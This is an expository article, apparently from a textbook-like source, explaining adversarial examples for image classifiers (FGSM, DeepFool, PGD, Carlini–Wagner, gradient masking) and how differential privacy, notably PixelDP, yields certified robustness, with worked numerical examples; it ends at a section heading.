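# Differential privacy as a defence against adversarial examples

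## Adversarial examples, FGSM, DeepFool and differential privacy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Differential privacy is a property of randomised computations that limits how far the distribution of the output can shift when one record of the input changes. Adversarial examples come from research on image recognition, and differential privacy comes from the problem of publishing statistics about confidential databases. The two are connected because an attacker looks for a small change of input with a large effect on the output, and differential privacy limits the effect of any small change.

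Differential privacy is used in neural networks in two ways. *Pixel-level privacy* treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and adds noise when the trained network makes a prediction. The limit that differential privacy places on changes in the output then applies to changes in the image, which makes it a defence against adversarial examples. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) proposed this defence, called PixelDP, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. *Private training* treats the training set as the database and each training example as a record, and adds noise during training, usually through an algorithm called DP-SGD. It protects the people whose data is in the training set but does not guarantee robustness to altered test images. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*,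 and Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, measured whether private training nevertheless makes models easier or harder to attack.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". They took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change to its pixels that would make a network return a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every image they tried on all the networks they studied, and the changes were hard to see. On MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier and a small neural network to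 zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. Because networks tolerate so much random change, deliberately adding noise is a possible defence.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why a tiny change to an input can have a large effect. The model multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by an amount $r$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by $r\,m\,n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. With the 784 pixels of MNIST and $r = 0.1$, the increase is $78.4\,m$, which is 78.4 times the effect of moving one pixel of average weight across its whole range, although no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of that range. Random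 noise has a much smaller effect because its contributions have mean zero and largely cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply to them.

To speak of "small" changes one needs a ruler. Write $x$ for the original image, $x' = x + v$ for the altered one, and $v$ for the change. Three norms are in common use:

$$\|v\|_1=\sum_i |v_i|,\qquad \|v\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2},\qquad \|v\|_\infty=\max_i |v_i|.$$

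The 1-norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, the 2-norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ∞-norm is the largest change to any one pixel. Some papers also use a "0-norm", the number of pixels that differ, which suits an attack such as a sticker on a road sign. The *attack size* $r$ is the largest value of $\|v\|$ that the attacker may use. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that, with pixel values on the scale from 0 to 1, turning one greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off is a change of size 1 in both the 2-norm and the ∞-norm.

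The size of an attack depends on the norm used to measure it. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image changes by 0.1, the ∞-norm of the change is 0.1 and its 2-norm is $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. A defence that holds up to 0.5 in the 2-norm may therefore give no protection against an attack of 0.1 in the ∞-norm.

None of these norms captures what people see as similar. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this way of limiting the attacker "highly limited" and unrealistic, since a real attacker may rotate an image or swap its background. They still defend it because a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too. Withstanding these small changes does not guarantee that a model will be robust in those conditions.

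### What the attacker knows

A *threat model* specifies the attacker's goal, what changes they can make, and what they know about the model. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give any wrong label, while in a targeted attack they want one particular wrong label. A *white-box* attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, while a *black-box* attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most send it inputs and read its outputs.

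Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples computed for one network often fooled another with a different architecture or different training images. A black-box attacker, who cannot see the target model's parameters, can therefore train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples for it, and use them against the target.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. They allow the defender to keep secret any random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. This exception matters for any defence built on noise. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the same rule in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, where the white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence,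 and lacks only the random draws made at test time.

An *adaptive attack* is designed with full knowledge of a defence in order to defeat it. An existing attack run at its default settings is not adaptive, however strong it is, because its inventors tuned it against older defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats tests against an attacker unaware of the defence as only a sanity check, and considers it a red flag when an adaptive attack does hardly better than one that ignores the defence.

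A successful attack proves that a model is not robust to perturbations of that size, but a failed one proves very little, since a better attack may exist. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, and only a proof can give a lower bound. Differential privacy is of interest as a defence because it supplies such proofs.

### FGSM and DeepFool

Most papers on attacks use $\varepsilon$ for the attack size, which is also the standard symbol for the main parameter of differential privacy. Boenisch and colleagues use it for both in one paper. Here, $r$ is the attack size, $\varepsilon$ is used only for privacy, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of any noise the defender adds.

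The *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. It starts from the loss $L(x, y)$, the quantity that training tries to make small and that measures how badly the model does on input $x$ with true label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that pixel changes. FGSM keeps the directions and throws away the rates:

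$$x' = x + r\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $r$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within $r$ in the ∞-norm could raise it further. The attacker computes only one gradient, then clips the perturbed image to the valid range of pixel values, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

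At $r = 0.25$ on MNIST, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier (softmax regression) to 99.9%. A deeper network, called a maxout network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 per pixel is plainly visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues consider it justified because each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and people read the altered digits without trouble.

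*DeepFool* takes the opposite approach. FGSM fixes the size of the step and leaves open whether the label will change. DeepFool keeps going until the label changes, and tries to get there by the shortest route. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a linear classifier for two classes, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, which assigns one class where $f$ is positive and the other where it is negative. The boundary is the flat surface $f(x) = 0$, and the shortest way to a flat surface is straight at it:

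$$v = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|v\|_2=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network by its linear approximation at the current point, takes the step that would reach the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point. With more than two classes there are several boundaries to choose from. Let $f_k$ be the network's score for class $k$ and $k_0$ the class it assigned at the start. At each round the attack computes, for every other class,

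$$\frac{|f_k(x)-f_{k_0}(x)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x)-\nabla f_{k_0}(x)\|_2},$$

which estimates the distance to the boundary with class $k$, and it steps towards the nearest. The loop ends when the label changes. Since the steps can converge to a point right on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 to land on the other side. The procedure is greedy and carries no guarantee of finding the true minimum, though in their experiments the changes were very small.

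DeepFool changes images much less than FGSM does. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, the average DeepFool change had a 2-norm of 0.19% of the image's own, against 4.7% for FGSM. On a small MNIST network, the figures were 20% and 100%. The comparison slightly favours DeepFool because it uses the 2-norm, which DeepFool tries to minimise and FGSM does not, and because FGSM had to use one step size for the whole data set (the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images). FGSM was five to ten times faster. On some data sets it never reached 100% success, however large the step, so resisting FGSM is weak evidence that a model is robust.

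A classifier with two inputs shows both attacks at work. Let

$$f(x)=3x_1+4x_2-5,\qquad x=(1.5,\;0.5),$$

so that $f(x) = 4.5 + 2 - 5 = 1.5$ and the point lies on the positive side. (The inputs are plain numbers and not pixels, so no clipping applies.) The weight vector $(3, 4)$ has a 2-norm of 5.

DeepFool's step is $-\tfrac{1.5}{25}(3,4) = (-0.18,\,-0.24)$, which has length $1.5/5 = 0.30$. It leads to $(1.32,\,0.26)$, where $f$ is zero, and the extra 2% moves the point across the decision boundary to $f = -0.03$. One round is enough because the classifier is linear.

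Both weights are positive, so FGSM lowers both coordinates by the same amount $r$, and $f$ falls by $3r + 4r = 7r$. The point reaches the boundary at $r = 1.5/7 \approx 0.214$, and any larger $r$ flips the label. The length of this step is $0.214 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.303$, slightly more than DeepFool's. A third option is to reach the boundary by lowering only $x_2$, which has the larger weight, by $1.5/4 = 0.375$.

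| Step to the boundary | Change $v$ | 1-norm | 2-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower $x_2$ only | (0, −0.375) | **0.375** | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| DeepFool | (−0.18, −0.24) | 0.42 | **0.30** | 0.24 |
| FGSM | (−0.214, −0.214) | 0.429 | 0.303 | **0.214** |

Each step is the shortest possible in one norm but longer than necessary in the other two. The differences in length are slight with two inputs but can be large with thousands of pixels of very unequal weight. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a version of DeepFool for the ∞-norm, which on a linear classifier takes the same step as FGSM with the smallest sufficient $r$.

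Later evaluations rely mostly on two stronger attacks. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size $a$ and pulls the result back into the allowed region each time:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+a\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big),$$

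where $\Pi$ maps a point to the nearest one within $r$ of the original image. A single step of size $r$ from the image itself is FGSM again. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, from which they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The *Carlini–Wagner attack* resembles DeepFool in looking for the smallest change that works, but it hands the search to a general-purpose optimiser. For a target class $t$ it minimises

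$$\|v\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x+v)-Z_t(x+v),\;-\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ before conversion into probabilities and $\kappa \ge 0$ sets how confident the wrong answer should be. The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the target's score above the rest. A binary search finds a suitable weight $c$, and a change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner tried their attacks on defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and succeeded on every image.

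### Gradient masking

FGSM, DeepFool, PGD and Carlini–Wagner all use a model's gradients to find adversarial examples, so they fail when the gradients are useless. *Gradient masking* occurs when these attacks fail for this reason even though adversarial examples still exist, which makes the model look robust when it is not. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They did not examine defences that came with proofs of robustness.

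One cause they describe is randomness, which affects defences that add noise. If the network draws new noise for every prediction, the gradient from a single draw is a poor estimate of the direction the attacker needs. The gradient of the average prediction equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can draw the noise many times, compute a gradient for each draw and follow their mean. A test that skips this step can overstate a noisy model's robustness.

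Boenisch and colleagues collect from earlier work the signs of a model whose gradients are in order:

- attacks with many steps succeed more often than one-step attacks, and further steps help;
- white-box attacks do better than black-box ones, including those carried over from a similar substitute model;
- attacks that use gradients do better than attacks that do not;
- a larger $r$ brings more success, and with no limit on $r$ the success rate reaches 100%.

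The last point holds for any classifier, since an attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If one of these signs is missing, the attack probably got stuck. Athalye and colleagues add that brute-force random search should not find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined differential privacy in 2006. It applies when an analyst publishes a result computed from a database with one record per person. Suppose a hospital reports how many of its patients have diabetes. Someone who knows the status of every patient but one can find the last patient's status by subtraction. To prevent this, the hospital adds random noise to the count, and differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives.

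Two databases are *neighbours* if they differ in exactly one record. A randomised computation $A$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for all neighbours $d$ and $d'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(d)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(d')\in S]+\delta .$$

The probabilities are taken only over the noise in $A$, with the databases fixed. The inequality also holds with $d$ and $d'$ swapped. With $\delta = 0$, changing one record can therefore raise or lower the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is about 1.1 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 2.7 for $\varepsilon = 1$. A positive $\delta$ allows the probability to exceed this bound by at most $\delta$. Boenisch and colleagues interpret $\delta$ as the probability that the stricter guarantee, with $\delta = 0$, fails. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give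 a stricter guarantee.

The amount of noise a computation needs depends on its *sensitivity* $\Delta$, the most that its exact result can change between neighbours. A count has sensitivity 1. The *Laplace mechanism* adds noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|z|/b}$, with scale $b=\Delta/\varepsilon$ and standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt2\,\Delta/\varepsilon$. Changing one record moves the centre of this distribution by at most $\Delta$, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/b}=e^{\varepsilon}$, so the mechanism satisfies the definition of differential privacy with $\delta=0$.

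Suppose 40 patients have diabetes in one version of the hospital's database and 41 in its neighbour, and take $\varepsilon=0.5$. The noise then has scale 2 and standard deviation $\sigma\approx2.8$. The probability of publishing a figure of 41 or more is $\tfrac12 e^{-1/2}\approx0.303$ if the true count is 40, and 0.5 if it is 41. The ratio of these probabilities is $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$, the largest that $\varepsilon=0.5$ allows. An observer who sees such a figure learns only a little about the last patient.

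The *Gaussian mechanism* adds normally distributed noise with

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta_2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1,$$

where $\Delta_2$ is the sensitivity with the change in the result measured in the 2-norm. It always needs $\delta>0$. When the centre of a bell curve moves, the ratio of the old density to the new grows without limit towards the tails, so no finite factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ covers every outcome, and $\delta$ has to absorb the far tail. For the hospital's count with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ the formula gives $\sigma\approx9.7$, more than three times the Laplace figure. Gaussian noise pays off when the result is a long list of numbers, because the Laplace mechanism has to use the 1-norm. If one record can shift each of 784 numbers by 0.1, the sensitivity is 78.4 in the 1-norm and 2.8 in the 2-norm.

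The defence relies mainly on two consequences of the definition. The first, *post-processing*, is that anything computed from the output of an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private computation, without using the data again, is also $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private. The hospital can round its noisy count or use it in a forecast without weakening the guarantee. This holds because any event concerning the processed result corresponds to some set $S$ of original outputs, and the inequality already covers every $S$. In a neural network, the guarantee from noise added at an early layer therefore still holds after all the later layers.

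The other is *group privacy*, which extends the guarantee to databases that differ in $k$ records. A chain of $k$ single-record changes connects two such databases, and the inequality applies at each step. The factors multiply to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, and the additive term grows to $\delta\,(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon})$. If three records change in the hospital example, the comparison is between 40 and 43. The probability of a figure of 43 or more is then 0.112 in one case and 0.5 in the other, a ratio of $e^{1.5}\approx4.5$. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of changed records grows, unless the noise also increases.

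The definition of differential privacy can also apply to records that don't describe people and to distances other than the number of differing records. Lecuyer and colleagues state it for any measure of distance, including the $p$-norms used in the attack literature, by replacing "differ in one record" with "lie within distance 1". Sensitivity then becomes the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For the linear classifier $f(x)=3x_1+4x_2-5$, it is 4 if the input change is measured in the 1-norm, 5 in the 2-norm and 7 in the ∞-norm. Dividing the score of 1.5 by the 2-norm sensitivity gives the length of DeepFool's attack, 0.30, and dividing it by the ∞-norm sensitivity gives the length of FGSM's, 0.214. An ordinary deep network comes with no bound on its sensitivity, and Lecuyer and colleagues attribute its vulnerability to adversarial examples to this.

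## Why differential privacy implies stable predictions

Lecuyer and colleagues add noise inside a network so that its scores satisfy differential privacy with respect to the pixels of the image. If the winning class has a large enough lead on average, no attack up to a given size can change the prediction.

### The image as a database

A classifier for $K$ classes turns an image $x$ into $K$ scores, each between 0 and 1 and together adding up to 1. It returns the class with the highest score. With noise in the network, the scores vary from run to run on the same image. Write $A_k(x)$ for the random score of class $k$ and $\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)]$ for its average over the noise. PixelDP returns the class with the highest average:

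$$f(x)=\arg\max_k\; \mathbb{E}[A_k(x)].$$

Each run of the network is random, but the averages are fixed for a given image, so $f$ always assigns that image the same class.

If the pixels are the records, two images $x$ and $x'=x+v$ are neighbours when $\|v\|\le r$, in whichever norm limits the attacker. In the 0-norm, neighbours differ in at most $r$ pixels, while in the other norms every pixel may differ a little. The scores satisfy *pixel-level privacy* if they are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private for these neighbours. Adding noise at an early layer is enough to achieve this, because post-processing preserves differential privacy.

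By limiting what an observer can learn about a record from the output, differential privacy also limits how much an attacker can change the output by altering the record. No one's secret is at stake in this use of privacy, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls "conceptual rather than sociological".

### A bound on the average score

The privacy inequality is about the probabilities of outcomes, while the classifier compares averages. Lecuyer and colleagues connect the two with a lemma that they call the *expected output stability bound*. Suppose a random output $A$ always lies between 0 and some number $b$ and satisfies the privacy inequality. Then, for every $v$ with $\|v\|\le r$,

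$$\mathbb{E}[A(x)]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A(x+v)]+b\,\delta .$$

The proof rests on a standard formula for the average of a quantity that is never negative. For each threshold $t$, take the probability that the quantity exceeds $t$, and integrate over all thresholds:

$$\mathbb{E}[A(x)]=\int_0^b \Pr[A(x)>t]\,dt .$$

For example, suppose a score is 0.2 in half of the runs and 0.8 in the other half. It exceeds every threshold below 0.2 with probability 1, and every threshold from 0.2 up to 0.8 with probability ½. The integral of these probabilities over the thresholds is $0.2+0.6\times\tfrac12=0.5$, which is the average score.

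For each $t$, "the output exceeds $t$" is an event concerning the output, so the privacy inequality applies to it. Writing $x'$ for $x+v$,

$$\int_0^b \Pr[A(x)>t]\,dt\;\le\;\int_0^b\big(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(x')>t]+\delta\big)\,dt\;=\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A(x')]+b\,\delta ,$$

which completes the proof. Class scores lie between 0 and 1, so for them $b=1$. Being neighbours is symmetric, so the bound also holds with $x$ and $x'$ swapped.

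### From stable scores to a stable label

Let $k$ be the class that wins on the original image $x$, and let $x'$ be any image that the attacker can reach. Applying the lemma to the winner gives the lowest value to which the attack can push its average score:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x')]\;\ge\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)]-\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

Applying it with the images swapped gives the highest value that any other class $i$ can reach:

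$$\mathbb{E}[A_i(x')]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)]+\delta .$$

The winner stays ahead if its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every rival. Requiring this and multiplying through by $e^{\varepsilon}$ gives the robustness condition of Lecuyer and colleagues:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)]\;>\;e^{2\varepsilon}\max_{i\ne k}\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

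The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is squared because the attack may both divide the winner's score by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and multiply the runner-up's by it. A prediction that passes has a *certificate* for attack size $r$.

The condition depends only on the average scores for the given image and the two privacy parameters, not on how the attacker searches. It therefore covers FGSM, DeepFool and any future attack, including white-box attacks, as long as the change stays within $r$.

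### A numerical check

Lecuyer and colleagues trained their networks with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. At these values $e^{2\varepsilon}\approx7.39$ and $(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta\approx0.186$, so the top average score has to exceed 0.186 plus 7.39 times the runner-up's.

| ε | Top score | Runner-up | Top score under attack, at least | Runner-up under attack, at most | Top score needed | Result |
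|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.313 | 0.186 | 0.555 | passes |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.925 | fails |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.516 | 0.215 | 0.404 | passes |

The last row uses the same network and noise as the row above it, but an attack of half the size. For Gaussian noise with fixed $\delta$, $\sigma$ is proportional to $r/\varepsilon$, so halving $r$ at the same $\sigma$ halves $\varepsilon$. If the noise is added directly to the pixels and the attacker can change the image by up to 0.1 in the 2-norm, then $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ require $\sigma\approx0.25$. The same noise gives $\varepsilon=0.5$ for changes of up to 0.05. Scores of 0.90 and 0.10 already pass at $\varepsilon=0.98$, so this prediction is certified against attacks of up to 98% of the full size.

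A prediction can pass the test without high confidence. With a hundred classes and $\varepsilon=1$, an average score of 0.30 for the winner is enough if every rival averages at most 0.01, because the threshold is then at most $7.39\times0.01+0.186\approx0.26$.

Failing the condition does not prove that an attack exists. For the failing pair, 0.90 and 0.10, the combined score of all classes other than the winner is also a private quantity between 0 and 1, and it averages 0.10 on the original image. By the lemma, it can rise to at most $e\times0.10+0.05\approx0.322$ under attack. The winner's score therefore stays at or above 0.678, and the label cannot change. The condition fails here because it bounds the winner and the runner-up separately, without using the fact that the scores add up to 1. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes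 the certified sizes obtained from differential privacy in this way as "sound but slack", and later analyses of the same noise certify larger attacks.

### What the guarantee depends on

**The scores must be bounded.** The term $b\delta$ in the lemma grows with the largest possible output, $b$. If the output had no upper limit, an event of probability $\delta$ could contribute any amount to the average, and the lemma would give no useful bound. The lemma works for probabilities, which are at most 1, but it doesn't work for a network's raw scores before conversion into probabilities unless $\delta=0$.

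An early version of the paper by Lecuyer and colleagues wrongly extended the lemma to negative outputs. A computation that always returns −1 is perfectly private, but the lemma would require $-1\le e^{\varepsilon}\times(-1)$, which is false for every positive $\varepsilon$. The corrected version bounds the positive and negative parts of the output separately, which allows the method to cover networks that predict a number instead of a class. The error did not affect the results for classification, where scores are never negative.

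**The guarantee covers the average over the noise.** Suppose each run of the network gives one class a score of 1 and the rest 0, and the right class wins 90% of the runs on an unmodified image. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound allows an attack to raise the share of wrong runs from 10% to almost a third. At that rate, the averaged prediction would still be right, but a system that ran the network only once would often be wrong. The exact average cannot be computed for a deep network, so PixelDP estimates it from repeated runs, and its certificates hold with a high probability that the defender chooses.

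$\delta$ is not the chance that a certificate is false, though reading it as a failure probability makes sense for a database. A hospital that published all its records with probability 0.05, and nothing otherwise, would satisfy the definition with $\delta=0.05$. This is why *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) requires $\delta$ to shrink faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the number of records.

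A classifier can use a much larger $\delta$. An event of probability $\delta$ can shift the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most $\delta$, and the robustness condition already subtracts this worst case, so if the averages were exact, every certificate would be certain to hold for any $\delta$. A large $\delta$ makes certificates harder to obtain. With $\delta=0$, the scores 0.90 and 0.10 would meet the condition at $\varepsilon=1$, since $0.90>0.739$.

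**The guarantee covers only changes within the norm ball.** Lecuyer and colleagues restrict their claims to norm-bounded attacks. A white stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide still looks like the digit 1 after moving one pixel to the side. The move changes 40 pixels by 1 each, a 2-norm of $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$, so a certificate for changes with a 2-norm of up to 0.5 does not cover it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give rotations and shifts as examples of attacks that such certificates are unlikely to cover.

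**A stable prediction can be wrong.** The condition compares the network's scores with one another, not with the true label. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same class an average score of 0.75 for every image. Its output is perfectly private, so every image passes the condition, whatever it shows. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a labelled test set by counting only predictions that are both correct and certified, but it can't be calculated in deployment, where the true labels are unknown.

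Cullen and colleagues also point out that an adversarial example can itself have a certificate, so a certificate does not show whether someone has tampered with an image. This is correct, but its consequences are limited because the neighbour relation is symmetric. Suppose the image that arrives has a certificate for size $r$ and the attacker changed the original by at most $r$. The original then lies inside the certified ball and has the same label, so the tampering did not affect the prediction. An adversarial example with a certificate for size $r$ must therefore lie more than $r$ from an original that the network classified correctly. The objection is serious when the defender does not know how much the attacker may change, as is usual outside a benchmark. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker can use certificates to rule out regions that contain no adversarial examples and so narrow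 the search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Private training and robust statistics

Differential privacy has links to robustness in two other settings, and in both the database is a data set instead of a single image.

| | Pixel-level privacy | Private training | Robust statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | One test image | The training set | A sample of measurements |
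| Change | Pixels, within a norm ball | One training example | Some of the measurements |
| What stays nearly the same | The average scores for that image | The distribution of the trained model | An estimate such as the median |

Lecuyer and colleagues state that neither private training's guarantee nor PixelDP's provides the other. Private training ensures that a model would probably have been much the same if any one training example had been left out, but the model can still be very sensitive to small changes in its input. For example, private training on a large data set could produce a linear classifier with weights so large that a small change to the pixels would change its score a lot. PixelDP's training procedure does not limit what the network memorises about its training images.

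When an analysis is private with respect to its data set, its results tend to carry over to new data from the same source. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) derives bounds on how well they carry over. One step of its argument is much like the lemma above, using a privacy-type inequality to bound how far the average of a quantity with a fixed upper limit can move. Because that inequality compares data sets, the result applies to new data and gives no protection against altered pixels.

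The link between differential privacy and robust statistics is older. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a few bad measurements cannot change much. The measurements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and a median of 3. If 500 replaces the 5, the mean rises to 102 while the median stays at 3. Dwork and Lei argued that such estimates are a good starting point for private ones, because an estimate that barely depends on any single record needs little noise to hide that record.

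The two requirements still differ, because robustness theorems assume that most of the data comes from a well-behaved distribution, while privacy has to hold for every data set. For example, the median of 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 is 0, but changing a single 0 to 100 moves it to 100. Dwork and Lei handle such cases by first testing privately how many records would have to change to move the estimate noticeably. If the number is too small, their procedure returns no answer. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) adds that robustness is about outliers, while privacy also requires an estimate to be insensitive to changes in ordinary measurements.

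*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gave a general method for turning robust estimators into private ones, with the best possible trade-offs for many problems. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends the result from properties of the underlying population to properties of the sample. This research mostly uses robustness to obtain privacy, whereas PixelDP does the reverse. It also considers corruption in the records of a data set, so it does not address adversarial examples at prediction time.

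### A more general formulation

Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, compare the two definitions without tying them to a particular network or kind of noise. They consider any *probabilistic mapping* $M$, which assigns to each input $x$ a probability distribution $M(x)$ over outputs. To measure how far apart two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are, with densities $p$ and $q$, they use the *Rényi divergence* of order $\lambda>1$:

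$$D_\lambda(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\,\log\int q(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{\lambda}dy .$$

The Rényi divergence $D_\lambda(P,Q)$ is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to outputs that are much more likely under $P$ than under $Q$. As $\lambda$ tends to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio of $P$'s density to $Q$'s. Differential privacy with $\delta=0$ requires this limit to be at most $\varepsilon$ for the output distributions of any two inputs within distance $r$ of each other. *Rényi differential privacy*, which Mironov proposed in 2017, instead requires $D_\lambda(M(x),M(x'))\le\varepsilon$ at a chosen order $\lambda$ for all such pairs of inputs.

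Pinot and colleagues define robustness for randomised classifiers in the same terms. A classifier $M$ is robust at level $\gamma$ if, for an input $x$ drawn from the data distribution, the probability that some $x'$ within distance $r$ of $x$ has $D_\lambda(M(x'),M(x))>\varepsilon$ is at most $\gamma$. They claim that robustness with $\gamma=0$ is equivalent to Rényi differential privacy that holds "almost surely", meaning for all inputs except a set with probability zero under the data distribution. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions.

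This formulation adds three things to the argument of Lecuyer and colleagues. Robustness in this sense also implies privacy. The formulation can describe Gaussian noise without a $\delta$, because the Rényi divergence between a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the same Gaussian shifted by $v$ is $\lambda\|v\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is finite at every order $\lambda$. A positive $\gamma$ also allows a small share of inputs to be fragile, which the standard definition of differential privacy does not permit.

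The equivalence limits how far the output distribution can move, so it certifies a label only if the winning class has a large enough lead. It also holds only when privacy and robustness refer to the same inputs and the same distance. Pinot and colleagues suggest that applications needing both, such as image or voice classification, could use the same tools for the two problems. This works for hiding details of an image that a user submits, but it does not protect the training data, because the training set and the test image are different inputs.

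They also propose that defenders against adversarial examples could use noise mechanisms from the privacy literature, and that researchers checking privacy guarantees could adapt tests developed for robustness. Their companion paper, *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019), applies the first idea. It proves robustness as they define it for noise from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian distribution, and gives an upper limit on how much accuracy an attack can remove.

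*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses robustness to obtain privacy. If a prediction provably stays the same for all inputs within distance $R$, then someone who sees only the prediction cannot tell which of those inputs the user submitted. The method certifies this stability by random sampling, with confidence $1-\alpha$, so the observer's advantage in telling two such inputs apart is at most $\alpha/2$. In a test on a sensitive numerical attribute, the defence increased the median width of the range of values compatible with a released prediction from 23.50 to 29.96.

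## PixelDP: how the defence is built and what it certifies

PixelDP adds a layer of random noise to an image classifier, averages the classifier's scores over many noisy runs, and searches for the largest attack size at which the robustness condition still holds. Lecuyer and colleagues published the design and the results below in 2018 and 2019. Until then, researchers had tested certified defences only on small networks and data sets, but PixelDP worked on Google's Inception network and ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

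### One noise layer for the whole network

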